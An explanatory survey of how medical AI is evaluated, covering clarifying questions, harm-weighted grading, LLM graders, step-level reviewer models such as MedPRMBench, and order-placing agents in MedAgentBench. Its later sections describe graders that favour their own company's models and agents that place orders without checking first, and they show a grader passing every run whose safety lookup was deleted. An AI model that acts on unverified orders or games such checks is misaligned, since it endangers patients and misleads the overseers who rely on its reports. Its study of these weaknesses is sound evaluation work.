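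*PSEBench* (2026) tests how models triage patient safety events, which are incidents that harmed a patient or could have. In 1,362 of its cases, a needed fact is missing and the model can ask for it. The leading Claude, Gemini and GPT models asked about one question per case. Several others often asked nothing, including gpt-oss-120b, the model used in the study of NHS patients. Models specially trained for medicine almost never asked. Llama 3.1 8B asked four or more questions in most cases but rarely identified the missing fact, so scoring models by the number of questions they ask would rate it too highly.

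### Rubrics written by physicians

HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric, a list of criteria from physicians for judging an answer. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the benchmark's seven themes, including context-seeking, the ability to detect that important details are missing and ask for them. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's verdicts matched physicians' about as closely as physicians' matched each other.

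A rubric can penalise a missing question even when the final advice happens to be right. But the overall score adds up credit for many qualities, so a model that loses points for not asking about kidney disease can regain them with a clear explanation.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would score requests for information separately, from 1 to 5. Before grading, testers decide which requests are essential in each case and which are only useful. A model gets a 2 if it makes some relevant requests but misses an essential one, or makes it too late to affect the decision. It gets a 3 if it makes every essential request but its requests are badly prioritised or unfocused. A request counts even if the patient can't answer it. That seems right because the model has done its part of the check by asking, though it still has to handle the missing answer safely.

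OpenAI's newer test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations with clinicians and adjusts the score for the length of the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's own results:

- GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for doctors: 59.0
- GPT-5.4 alone: 48.1
- Claude Opus 4.7: 47.0
- Answers written by physicians: 43.7

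OpenAI designed both the test and the product with the highest score, so independent results are more useful. The newest come from *InclusionMed*, which dropped the original HealthBench because it no longer separated models well, and combined HealthBench Professional with four other benchmarks into an index from 0 to 100. Of 22 models, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at 49.1, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 48.9 and GPT-6 Astra at 45.1. The index also covers difficult diagnoses, research computing and insurance paperwork, so its scores don't measure how often models skip checks. The detailed results from HealthBench Professional are more relevant. All ten top models scored higher on communicating with patients than on making clinical decisions, and typical scores were lower for planning and carrying out treatment than for assessment and diagnosis.

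A short instruction can raise these scores. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes one that tells a model to identify missing information that could change the answer, ask focused questions when needed and state its assumptions. All four models tested on HealthBench Professional scored higher with the instruction. It also tells models to look for mistaken premises in the question, so better requests for information may explain only part of the gain.

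Patients may benefit less than the scores suggest. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) points out that automated tests tend to assume people know which details to share. Someone who doesn't know that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys has no reason to mention kidney disease unless the model asks.

### Grading by likely harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, graded medical advice by the harm it could do. They based 100 cases on real questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists, changing details to protect the patients' identities. For these cases they listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

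This method can penalise a skipped check whatever the result would have been. If the physicians rate a creatinine test as essential, a model loses credit for leaving it out even if the patient's kidneys are healthy.

In a revised version from 2026, Wu and colleagues report results for 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

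In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wanted to continue nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged the reaction, which was a contraindication, but still recommended the next infusion, given more slowly and with preventive drugs.

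The 80% figure includes missing treatments, advice and follow-up appointments as well as skipped checks, so it doesn't show that most severe errors were skipped checks. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The automated grader also often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. The benchmark gives limited evidence about how models handle missing facts, because the researchers added clarifying details to the cases, and these may have filled gaps that a model should have asked about.

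The main score weights mild errors at 1, moderate errors at 8 and severe errors at 24. Suppose a case has one appropriate action at each level. A model that leaves out only the mild one covers 32 of 33 points, or 97%. If it leaves out only the severe one, it covers 9 of 33, or 27%. An unweighted count would give both models two out of three.

Each case also had ten variants, each with a changed detail that the specialists judged should not affect the recommendations. Every model performed worse on these variants. They are a useful addition to paired cases because a model that changes its advice for no good reason will sometimes make the right change by chance.

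Averages can hide a serious omission. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm of omissions from 0 to 4 and lists the score for each scenario. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 scored 4, while the other five models scored 1 or 2.

### Contraindications in simulated consultations

In *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used language models to write conversations between doctors and patients, each with a medication risk built in. The test has 1,063 cases with a contraindication and 1,380 with a drug interaction. The model being tested reads the conversation and chooses from three drugs. One doesn't treat the complaint, one treats it but is unsafe for this patient, and one treats it safely. Like the wrong options in RxEval, the unsafe drug would make sense if the patient had no risk factor.

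DeepSeek-R1 did best, scoring 59.3% on contraindications and 38.1% on interactions. GPT-4 scored 42.9% and 30.4%. The eight models averaged 28.2% on interactions, below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

A score below chance suggests either that the models favored the unsafe drug or that the answer key contains errors. Zhao and colleagues counted a drug as safe if their database did not list the relevant risk for it, so a gap in the database could cause an unsafe drug to be marked correct. They also relied on GPT-4 to screen the cases for quality. The models tested are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Every conversation also states or implies the risk, so the test can't show whether a model would have asked about it.

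### From mistakes to repeatable questions

A mistake in a long conversation is hard to study because the next conversation may never reach the same point. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn such mistakes into fixed questions. One language model played a patient, another played the doctor, and two more graded the conversation. In one example, the patient mentioned taking ibuprofen. The model doctor proposed an antidepressant such as sertraline and claimed there were no major interactions, although taking the two together raises the risk of stomach bleeding.

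Another model then rewrote the patient's side as a single message, including the ibuprofen. The researchers gave each message to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept it if either model repeated the mistake. They kept 3,390 of 7,010 mistakes overall, and 524 of 791 for contraindications. Medical experts reviewed 299 of the resulting questions and confirmed 211 different ones as valid.

Twelve models answered the validated questions. GPT-5.2 scored highest with 53%, followed by GPT-5 with 44%, and Mistral Large scored lowest with 13%. All 12 passed a question on whether the model would assess the patient's drug allergies. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed a question on whether the model would ask about kidney and liver disease.

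Prescribing software also handles allergies better than kidney function, but one question on each is very little evidence. Two other questions concerned using an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to check for a risk of dangerous heart rhythms. Eleven models passed one and none passed the other. A model's result on a single question may depend more on the wording than on whether the model usually makes the check.

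The total scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed. This selection also puts those two models at a disadvantage. Each model could reply only once, so a model that would have asked about the kidneys later in the conversation still failed.

Fixed questions let a developer test whether a new version of a model repeats an old mistake. But once the questions are public, a model may learn the answers without learning to make the check. Wu and colleagues tested this by training a small model on the 30% of their cases they had released. It scored nearly perfectly on those cases but not on the 70% they had kept private.

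### Graders that agree for different reasons

Physicians can't read thousands of answers every time a company releases a new model, so most of these tests use a language model to grade them. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether answers to patients' questions were complete and compared their verdicts with clinicians'. The area under the curve ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, so the graders were at best somewhat better than chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers.

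When the grader and the clinician both considered an answer incomplete, they often disagreed about why. Their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of these cases, partly overlapped in 45.2%, and had nothing in common in 30.2%.

One of these answers was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician objected that it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader flagged that it left out warning signs and conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. That omission matters too, since a woman should know whether she has pre-eclampsia before she exercises. But revising the answer to satisfy the grader would not have fixed the problem the clinician found.

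The graders' false alarms were mostly about gaps that the clinicians did not consider essential. When the graders missed an incomplete answer, they usually showed no sign of having noticed the omission.

The 24.6% figure also depends on automated judgement, because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three graders, compared the reasons. The other two graders were Llama 3.3 70B and a medical model of the same size, and stronger models might do better.

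Wu and colleagues' grader did much better. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, its agreement with physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians. This is probably because its task was easier, since physicians had already listed the actions that mattered and the grader only had to find them in the answer. DeLucia and colleagues mostly used their graders to decide what was missing. When the graders worked from checklists written by a model, they did no better than chance.

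To score skipped checks, clinicians should decide which facts a model has to establish, and the grader should answer a narrow question, such as "Does the answer include a request for a creatinine result or a dose for each level of kidney function?" If the model requests tests through a program, the program can record the requests, so that part of the scoring needs no grader.

Scores also depend on which model does the grading. Afrasyab found that models tended to give higher scores to answers from their own company's models, even after adjusting for each grader's overall leniency. The effect was about 10 percentage points for GPT-5.5, and leaving out each company's own grader changed which model looked safest. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 50 conversations, but using graders from several companies is an easy precaution.

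### Several checks at once

A test score often describes one check at a time, while a treatment may need several. The woman with the leg clot needs at least six before her first injection: heparin allergy, kidney function, platelet count, bleeding, spinal procedures and other drugs that hinder clotting. Suppose a system makes each check 95% of the time, and missing one check doesn't affect its chance of missing another. The chance that it makes all six is

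0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

So it would skip at least one check for about 26 in every 100 patients, although its score on each check looks good.

| Each check made | All six made | Patients with at least one skipped check |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 53% | 47 in 100 |
| 95% of the time | 74% | 26 in 100 |
| 99% of the time | 94% | 6 in 100 |
| 99.9% of the time | 99.4% | 6 in 1,000 |

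In practice the checks are unlikely to be independent. A system might make all six for 95% of patients and none for the rest, for example because it sometimes fails to open the record. At the other extreme, it might never miss more than one check for the same patient. Each check would then be missed for a different 5% of patients, and only 70% would get all six.

An average of 95% fits both results, so testers need to report the share of patients for whom the system made every necessary check. Some tests of agents already work this way. In PhysicianBench, one of the benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, a case counts as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint.

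Showing that a system is highly reliable also takes many test cases. To make all six independent checks for 95% of patients, a system would have to make each one about 99.1% of the time. A system that made a given check for only 95% of patients would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting through a 20-case test without a miss.

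## Models that review reasoning for missing checks

Most graders in tests of medical AI read a finished answer and judge whether it is good enough. In a clinic, a reviewing model could be more useful by reading another model's reasoning before anyone acts on the advice and flagging the step where a check is missing. Researchers mostly build such reviewers as process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a chain of reasoning as correct or incorrect. They are called reward models because developers use the scores to reward another model for sound steps during its training.

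An outcome reward model gives a single score to the whole output. It could give a full score to a system that orders the right dose of enoxaparin for a healthy 40-year-old man without checking his kidney function. A process reward model scores each step, so it might detect the missing check.

### How a reviewer scores each step

A language model's four-step explanation of its treatment for the 78-year-old woman with the leg clot might leave out her creatinine. An ideal reviewer would label the steps as follows.

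| Step in the reasoning | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She has a clot in a deep vein, so she needs an anticoagulant. | + | Follows from the diagnosis |
| 2. Enoxaparin is a standard treatment for such clots. | + | True |
| 3. She weighs 50 kg, so at 1 mg per kilogram she should get 50 mg every 12 hours. | − | Sets the dose without her kidney function |
| 4. Staff should monitor her platelet count during treatment. | + | Sound advice |

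Zheng and colleagues, who built the MedPRMBench collection of planted errors, trained a reviewer of this kind. They started from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from their own company, Alibaba, and put a special marker at the end of every step. At each marker, the reviewer gives a probability that the step is correct, and a program flags the step if the probability is below 50%. During training, the reviewer received the question, the steps and the correct labels, and learned only to choose plus or minus at each marker.

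General models can do the same job without special training. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and 19 other models the question and the numbered steps, and asked them to mark each step with a plus or minus. They call these models prompted critics.

### Why an omission is hard to flag

Step 3 in the table contains no false statement. The arithmetic is right, and 50 mg every 12 hours is the ordinary dose for her weight. If the step had stated that her creatinine clearance was 82, a reviewer could have recalculated it and found the mistake. To flag the step as written, the reviewer has to know that the dose depends on kidney function, check the earlier steps for it, and notice that it's missing.

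It is also unclear which step should get the minus. One reader might put it on step 2, because nobody has asked about a heparin allergy. Another might accept step 3 for now, in case a later step adjusts the dose.

The reviewer can judge only what the other model wrote. If that model took the creatinine into account but didn't mention it, the reviewer may wrongly flag a missing check. If the other model wrote "kidney function is adequate" without checking the creatinine, a reviewer that can't see the record may accept the claim.

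Cheap methods of labeling training data can also miss omissions. To avoid paying people to read every step, some developers of models that review mathematical reasoning have a model continue from each step many times, and label the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. Applied to drug dosing, this method would usually label reasoning as sound even if it never mentioned the kidneys, because most patients have healthy kidneys and the dose would be right anyway.

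### How MedPRMBench plants a missing check

Zheng and colleagues released MedPRMBench in April 2026 and have since revised it. They took its questions from seven existing medical collections, keeping those that GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, answered wrongly at least half the time. Experts had already written out the reasoning for 57% of the test questions. Language models wrote the reasoning for the rest, and the researchers kept it only if it reached the right answer. They then planted the errors in four stages.

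1. They made a blueprint of the reasoning, a map that leads from the patient's findings to the conclusion. Where a model had written the reasoning, three models each listed the links between facts, and the researchers kept a link only if at least two of the three had found it. Notes on each blueprint mark the steps that matter most for safety and the steps that others depend on.
2. They chose from one to three of 14 error types for each question. For a missing prerequisite, a language model rewrote the reasoning to skip a step that later steps depend on. For a missing safety check, it removed a precaution against a serious danger, such as a fatal diagnosis or a drug interaction.
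3. A program compared the two versions and labelled every step that had changed as erroneous.
4. Physicians reviewed both versions and corrected the labels.

The instructions for the second stage include an example that is not a test question. A 45-year-old woman may have a clot in her lungs and needs a CT scan with injected contrast dye. She has no known allergies, and her last creatinine, three months ago, was 1.0. The correct reasoning is that she needs a new kidney test, because the old result may no longer hold, and that someone should ask her about earlier reactions to contrast. The corrupted reasoning is that contrast is safe because she has no known allergies, so she can go straight to the scan.

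That step omits her kidney function, and although its mention of allergies makes it look like a check, "no known allergies" may only mean that nobody has asked her about contrast. Doctors could still disagree about the right label. If the woman were close to collapse, waiting for a creatinine result might harm her more than the contrast would, much as waiting for a clotting test can harm a stroke patient.

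The third stage limits what kind of omission the test can contain. The program labels steps in the corrupted version that differ from the original, and the researchers discarded versions with no changed step. A rewrite that only deleted a step would have been discarded, so the remaining omissions all left some trace in the wording. In one test question, the original reasoning cited three blood tests to rule out the destruction of red blood cells. The corrupted version omits the tests and instead proceeds "under the assumption" that this is not the main cause. A model used in a hospital might never mention the possibility, which would be harder to flag.

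Eighty-six physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed nearly 15,000 candidate questions, and a second physician checked almost every review. Two physicians independently labelled the same 1,000 candidates and agreed on 84.7% of the steps (0.69 out of 1 after correction for chance), so even experts often disagree about which steps are wrong. The physicians also found mistakes in the supposedly correct reasoning in 12.2% of records. These were more common in reasoning written by experts (17.7%) than in reasoning written by models (5.3%).

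A physician's correction counted only if at least two of three language models supported it. The researchers dropped 1,600 candidates because the models rejected the correction. This rule protects against one physician's odd opinion, but it may also have removed errors that physicians can recognise and language models can't.

The finished test has 6,500 questions. Each has a correct chain of reasoning and a corrupted one, for a total of 13,000 chains and 113,910 labelled steps. Another 6,870 questions are for training.

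### PRMScore, recall and false alarms

Recall is the share of real errors that a reviewer flags. A reviewer can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so false alarms matter as much. Zheng and colleagues measure false alarms both as the share of correct steps that the reviewer flags in corrupted chains and as the share of entirely correct chains in which it flags anything.

Their main measure, PRMScore, combines finding errors with accepting correct steps:

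PRMScore = ½ × F1 for erroneous steps + ½ × F1 for correct steps

Each F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For erroneous steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong. The trained reviewer scored 82.5 on erroneous steps and 90.8 on correct ones, which gives a PRMScore of 86.6%.

| Reviewer | PRMScore | Erroneous steps flagged | Correct steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
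| Trained Qwen3-8B | 86.6% | 75.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 79.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7% | 82.5% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.8% | 64.0% | 27.7% |
| Meditron3-8B, a medical model | 46.8% | 9.7% | 3.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 39.0% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest PRMScore of the 20 prompted models. It flagged slightly more of the errors than the trained reviewer did, but it also flagged about a quarter of the correct steps, while the trained reviewer flagged one in 20. QwQ-32B flagged most of the steps, right or wrong. A reviewer that approved everything would score 38.5%, almost the same as QwQ-32B, but in a hospital it would miss every error, while QwQ-32B would raise many false alarms.

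The comparison between the trained reviewer's 86.6% and GPT-5.4's 75.4% favours the trained reviewer, which was trained on thousands of errors planted in the same way as those in the test. GPT-5.4 had to infer from a short instruction where the researchers drew the line between a weak step and a wrong one. In a side experiment on 800 questions, the researchers asked for a validity score for each step instead of a plus or minus, and GPT-5.4's result rose to about 80.6%. The new instructions or the different set of questions could explain the rise. Zheng and colleagues did not test more recent models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the 75.4% may understate what a current model can do.

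Errors that leave the answer unchanged seem to be slightly harder to find. Zheng and colleagues selected 700 questions in which the planted error did not affect the final answer, which is also true of many skipped checks. GPT-5.4 scored 72.8% on these, and the nine strongest general models lost 1.5 points on average. The researchers also chose these questions for their difficulty and low severity scores, so the unchanged answer may not explain the drop.

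### Recall for different errors

The trained reviewer's recall varies widely between error types, which the overall figure does not show. The examples below come from the researchers' definitions, and each percentage is the reviewer's recall for steps that physicians had assigned to that type.

| Error type | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Recommending a contrast CT without mentioning kidney function | 53.4% |
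| Claim that conflicts with the evidence | Recommending amoxicillin despite a recorded penicillin allergy | 67.2% |
| Missing safety check | Recommending a high dose of an anti-inflammatory painkiller to a patient on warfarin | 68.8% |
| Invented information | Treating creatinine as normal when the case gives no result | 86.4% |
| Narrow list of diagnoses | Considering only a heart attack in a patient with chest pain | 84.9% |
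| Wrong quantity | Entering wrong values in the creatinine clearance formula | 97.5% |

A skipped check can appear under several of these headings, depending on how the model skipped it. The reviewer caught almost every wrong quantity but failed to flag nearly half of the missing prerequisites and almost a third of the missing safety checks. This fits the idea that absent steps are harder to flag than false statements. That idea can't be the whole explanation, though, because the reviewer was good at catching incomplete lists of diagnoses and poor at catching claims that conflict with the evidence.

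The paper's main results table shows a better-looking result for the trained reviewer under missing prerequisites, a PRMScore of 84.1%. That score covers every step in any chain that contains such an error, so it includes credit for accepting the correct steps in those chains and for catching errors of other types.

For the prompted models, Zheng and colleagues report only whole-chain results, which count every erroneous step in a chain. In chains with a missing prerequisite, GPT-5.4 flagged 75.1% of erroneous steps and the trained reviewer flagged 68.2%. GPT-5.4 may be better at noticing missing prerequisites, but the additional steps it flagged could equally be other errors in the same chains.

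The trained reviewer's decisions also seem to depend little on the patient. Zheng and colleagues replaced each question with one about an unrelated case and left the reasoning unchanged. A careful reader would have objected to much of the reasoning, since it no longer matched the patient. The reviewer made the same decision as before on 96.7% of all steps and on 92.7% of steps with a missing safety check. Some claims are wrong for any patient, so a good reviewer would not have changed every decision. But whether a treatment needs a particular check often depends on the patient, and a reviewer that mostly judges the reasoning by itself will have trouble identifying which checks are needed.

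A trained reviewer may rely partly on wording to find errors. The researchers trained a simple program that counts the words in a single reasoning step, without access to the question or the other steps. On a sample matched for length and position, it reached a PRMScore of 67.6%. Planted errors evidently have some typical phrasing that a reviewer could learn, and a real skipped check might not share it.

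### Training on more missing checks

One possible remedy is to train the reviewer on more examples of missing checks. To measure the effect, Zheng and colleagues trained pairs of reviewers on equal numbers of questions. They removed every question containing a particular error type from one reviewer's training set. They removed the same number of questions from the other's, matching them for source, severity, length and number of errors, but kept nearly all the questions with that error type.

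| Effect of keeping the examples | Missing prerequisites | Missing safety checks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for that error type | +7.4 points | +20.2 points |
| Correct chains with a false alarm | +1.3 points | +1.6 points |
| PRMScore | −0.01 points | +0.57 points |

The examples helped with both types, but much more with safety checks, possibly because these concern a fairly short list of dangers, such as bleeding and allergies, whereas prerequisites vary more from case to case. PRMScore hardly changed in either column, so a developer looking only at that score could conclude that the examples made no difference. Many training questions contained several error types, so the gains in each column may not come entirely from examples of that type.

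The physicians' corrections to the labels raised recall and reduced false alarms, whereas adding examples of missing checks raised recall but also caused more false alarms. When the researchers trained the reviewer on the labels from before the physicians' review, recall for all errors fell by 6.6 points, and the share of correct chains with a false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%.

### What a reviewer would catch in 1,000 recommendations

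Suppose a hospital's language model writes 1,000 treatment recommendations with its reasoning, and 100 of them contain one skipped check each. The trained reviewer reads them all. The calculation below makes four assumptions:

- The reviewer flags skipped checks as often as it flagged them in the test.
- It raises a false alarm on 2.0% of the 900 sound recommendations, its rate on correct chains in the test.
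- The 900 contain no other errors.
- It never flags one of the 100 for the wrong reason.

| Result | If all 100 are missing prerequisites | If all 100 are missing safety checks |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped checks caught | 53 | 69 |
| Skipped checks missed | 47 | 31 |
| Sound recommendations wrongly flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Flags that are right | 53 of 71 (75%) | 69 of 87 (79%) |
| Unflagged recommendations with a skipped check | 47 of 929 (5%) | 31 of 913 (3%) |

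For missing prerequisites, about one in 20 of the recommendations the reviewer does not flag would still have a skipped check, compared with one in 10 recommendations without the reviewer. That is an improvement, but the rate is still too high for anyone to treat an unflagged recommendation as checked. Three out of four flags would be correct, a far higher share than for most allergy alerts.

The flags become less reliable when skipped checks are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations had a missing prerequisite, the reviewer would catch about five and wrongly flag about 20 sound ones. Four out of five flags would be false alarms, and clinicians might learn to ignore them, as they have with many alerts in prescribing software.

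The same comparison applies to the extra training examples. With 100 missing prerequisites, training on examples of that type would help catch about seven more and add about 12 false alarms. With 100 missing safety checks, training on safety-check examples would help catch 20 more and add 14 false alarms. The safety-check examples look worthwhile, but whether the prerequisite examples are depends on how much harm the seven missing prerequisites would have done if they hadn't been caught.

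Zheng and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on the same questions. Its PRMScore was almost the same as that of the 8-billion-parameter reviewer. It flagged more of the erroneous steps (83.0% compared with 75.7%), but it raised false alarms on 6.0% of correct chains. In the hospital, it would wrongly flag 54 sound recommendations instead of 18.

The paper doesn't give enough information to repeat the calculation for GPT-5.4. The model flagged 25.7% of correct steps, but those steps were in corrupted chains, where false alarms are more common. The trained reviewer flagged 4.8% of correct steps in corrupted chains but raised an alarm on only 2.0% of fully correct chains.

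### Planted errors and real ones

All these figures come from errors that researchers planted, and language models in hospitals may skip checks in other ways. The questions are English text, without scans or tables of laboratory results, and come from exams, case reports and research papers. Hospital records contain far more irrelevant detail, which could make a missing fact harder to notice.

The trained reviewer flagged 81.3% of incorrect steps in reasoning written by an expert, but only 69.1% in reasoning written by a language model. Some of this gap could be because the two sets of questions came from different collections. In the hospital example, a language model writes all the reasoning, so the reviewer may flag fewer than 53.4% of missing prerequisites.

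Wang (2025) describes another medical reviewer, a process reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B that checks notes written by language models. It told correct notes from notes with planted errors 98.8% of the time, but on the harder task of picking the note that physicians preferred, it was right only 56.2% of the time. Physicians may prefer a note for its clarity or length, so the lower score doesn't mean that the reviewer missed errors. Still, near-perfect results on one kind of test are weak evidence of how well a reviewer will do on another. Zheng and colleagues suggest testing reviewers on real mistakes by models, labelled by physicians, to see whether success with planted errors carries over.

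### Other medical reviewers

A reviewing model can't flag a missing kidney check if it lacks the information that the drug needs one. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tried to supply this information by retrieving passages from clinical guidelines and other medical sources and judging each reasoning step against them. For the woman with the leg clot, a passage on enoxaparin dosing would probably mention the reduced dose for severe kidney impairment. With this method, models of 8 billion parameters answered over 80% of MedQA's exam questions correctly.

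Med-PRM did much worse at finding the errors in MedPRMBench. It flagged 83.8% of erroneous steps, more than GPT-5.4, but also 60.1% of correct ones, and its PRMScore was 56.1%. Zheng and colleagues converted the questions to their own format and do not mention giving it any retrieved passages, so the test may have understated its ability. Still, the two results show that a reviewer can help a model choose exam answers without being precise enough to alert a doctor. Among the reviewers trained on mathematics that passed the researchers' quality control, the best flagged only 31.7% of the medical errors.

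A system that uses step scores also has to combine them into one judgment of the whole recommendation. If nine steps score 0.95 and the step that sets the dose scores 0.10, the average is still 0.87. *MAPLE* (2026) instead scores a chain by its worst step, because one wrong step can invalidate a medical conclusion. This method suits skipped checks, provided the reviewer gives the affected step a low score.

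Zheng and colleagues had three models answer each exam question 64 times and used their reviewer to choose among the answers. Picking the answer whose worst step scored highest was less accurate than a majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by the reviewer's scores improved accuracy in all six, but by at most 1.1 points. Exam accuracy doesn't measure whether the reviewer caught a skipped check that left the answer unchanged.

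A minus sign is also not much help to a doctor. She can see what is wrong with a false statement by reading the flagged step, but if the reviewer flags the correct sum in step 3 of the enoxaparin example, she has to work out what is missing. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises existing medical reviewers for giving scores with little or no justification, and for searching medical sources only a fixed number of times. It proposes a reviewer that can keep searching for evidence as it works. A comment such as "no creatinine result before the dose", with a link to the drug label, would be much easier to act on than a minus sign, and easier to overrule when it was wrong.

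Another approach is to tell the reviewer what each step should contain, so that it doesn't have to detect omissions unprompted. *FaithMed* (2026) judges each step of a model that searches for medical evidence, using criteria for that kind of step. The criteria are grouped under the traditional stages of evidence-based medicine: ask, acquire, appraise, apply and assess. A search step, for example, has to meet the "acquire" criteria, and the final answer has to meet the "assess" criteria. "Ask" here means framing a question that research can answer, not asking the patient for information. A developer could add a criterion for patient facts, but someone would still have to specify which facts each treatment needs.

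Once those facts are written down, a fixed rule can sometimes replace the reviewer's judgement. *Beyond Outcome Verification* describes reviewers that check intermediate steps with deterministic rules. The researchers applied them to judging the risk of bias in medical studies, a task with detailed official criteria. Their models scored up to 20% higher on F1 than the best existing models, and 6.5% higher than models rewarded only for correct final answers. For enoxaparin, a similar rule could reject any reasoning that sets a dose without first giving a dated creatinine result. The rule would catch every such omission in reasoning it could parse, but it would miss any precondition that nobody had listed.

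## Order-placing agents and gates that block unchecked orders

An agent that can read the record and place orders can look up missing facts itself. If a doctor tells it to start enoxaparin for the 78-year-old woman with the leg clot, it can check her creatinine before setting the dose, without asking anyone. If it skips that check, it orders twice the recommended daily amount. A doctor might question the same mistake in a chat window, but once the order is placed, a nurse may give the injection unless someone notices in time.

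An agent has to check the preconditions before it places an order, because a warning added afterwards doesn't undo the order. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether general-purpose agents stop when they should, gives no credit to an agent that acts first and warns later, or to one that silently guesses a missing detail, such as which patient the user meant. A gate can enforce the check. It is a program outside the model that lets an action through only when every precondition on its list holds.

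### MedAgentBench

Several later studies of order-placing agents build on the test in *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025). Two internal medicine doctors wrote its 300 tasks in ten categories, and its simulated record system holds 785,207 entries from 100 anonymised Stanford patients. The agent reads and writes through FHIR, the standard that most commercial record systems use to exchange data. It has at most eight rounds, and in each one it can request data, submit an entry or order, or finish.

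Half the tasks need only a lookup, and the other half require the agent to enter something in the record, such as a blood pressure, a referral or a drug order.

| Model | All tasks | Lookups only | Entries and orders | Tasks with three or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 69.7% | 85.3% | 54.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 72.0% | 56.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.0% | 52.7% | 71.3% | 63.3% |
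| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.3% | 50.0% | 42.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.3% | 34.0% | 42.7% | 5.6% |

Many failures had little to do with medicine. Gemini 2.0 Flash submitted invalid actions in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped a request in code markers that the instructions forbade. Other models found the right laboratory value but wrote a full sentence when the grader required only a number. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model would skip a check.

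These models are old, and scores have since risen a lot. A second version of the benchmark kept the same patients but gave agents a better prompt and tools for arithmetic and formatting. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, the second version also added a memory that stores a new instruction after each failure. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Patient, Different Order* that GPT-4.1 reached 91% with this version. *Cura 1T* (2026), written by the developers of the medical model of that name, reports that the model scored 94.0% on MedAgentBench and the best general model in their comparison scored 93.7%. The main remaining question is what a pass shows about whether an agent checks preconditions.

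### Orders that depend on a result

In the most relevant tasks, the agent should place an order only if a condition is met. In one, it should look up a patient's latest potassium level and order replacement potassium only if the level is below a threshold. The dose is 10 mEq for every 0.1 below the goal of 3.5, so a patient with a level of 3.2 should get 30 mEq. In another, it should order a new HbA1c test only if the last one is more than a year old.

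Missing results make conditional orders harder. One of MedAgentBench's lookup tasks is to report a magnesium level from the past 24 hours, or −1 if there isn't one. Suppose a doctor extends this task by telling the agent to order magnesium if the recent level is low and nothing if there is no recent level.

| Magnesium in the past 24 hours | Right action | Result if the agent never looks and orders nothing |
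|---|---|---|
| Low | Order a replacement | Wrong |
| Normal | Order nothing | Looks right |
| No result | Order nothing and report that the level is missing | No order, as required, but no report of the gap |

A grader that examines only the orders can't distinguish an agent that found a normal level from one that never opened the record. This matters for MedAgentBench because only three of its 300 original tasks require a medication order, as Ghafouri (2026) notes in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* An agent that never prescribed anything would make the right prescribing decision in nearly all the conditional medication tasks. That may partly explain why Llama 3.3 did better than Claude on the longest tasks, although formatting errors could also explain it.

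Ghafouri also tested whether the benchmark's grader could detect a skipped check. Ghafouri took 38 correct runs in which a laboratory lookup came before an order, then deleted the lookup and kept the order. The grader passed all 38.

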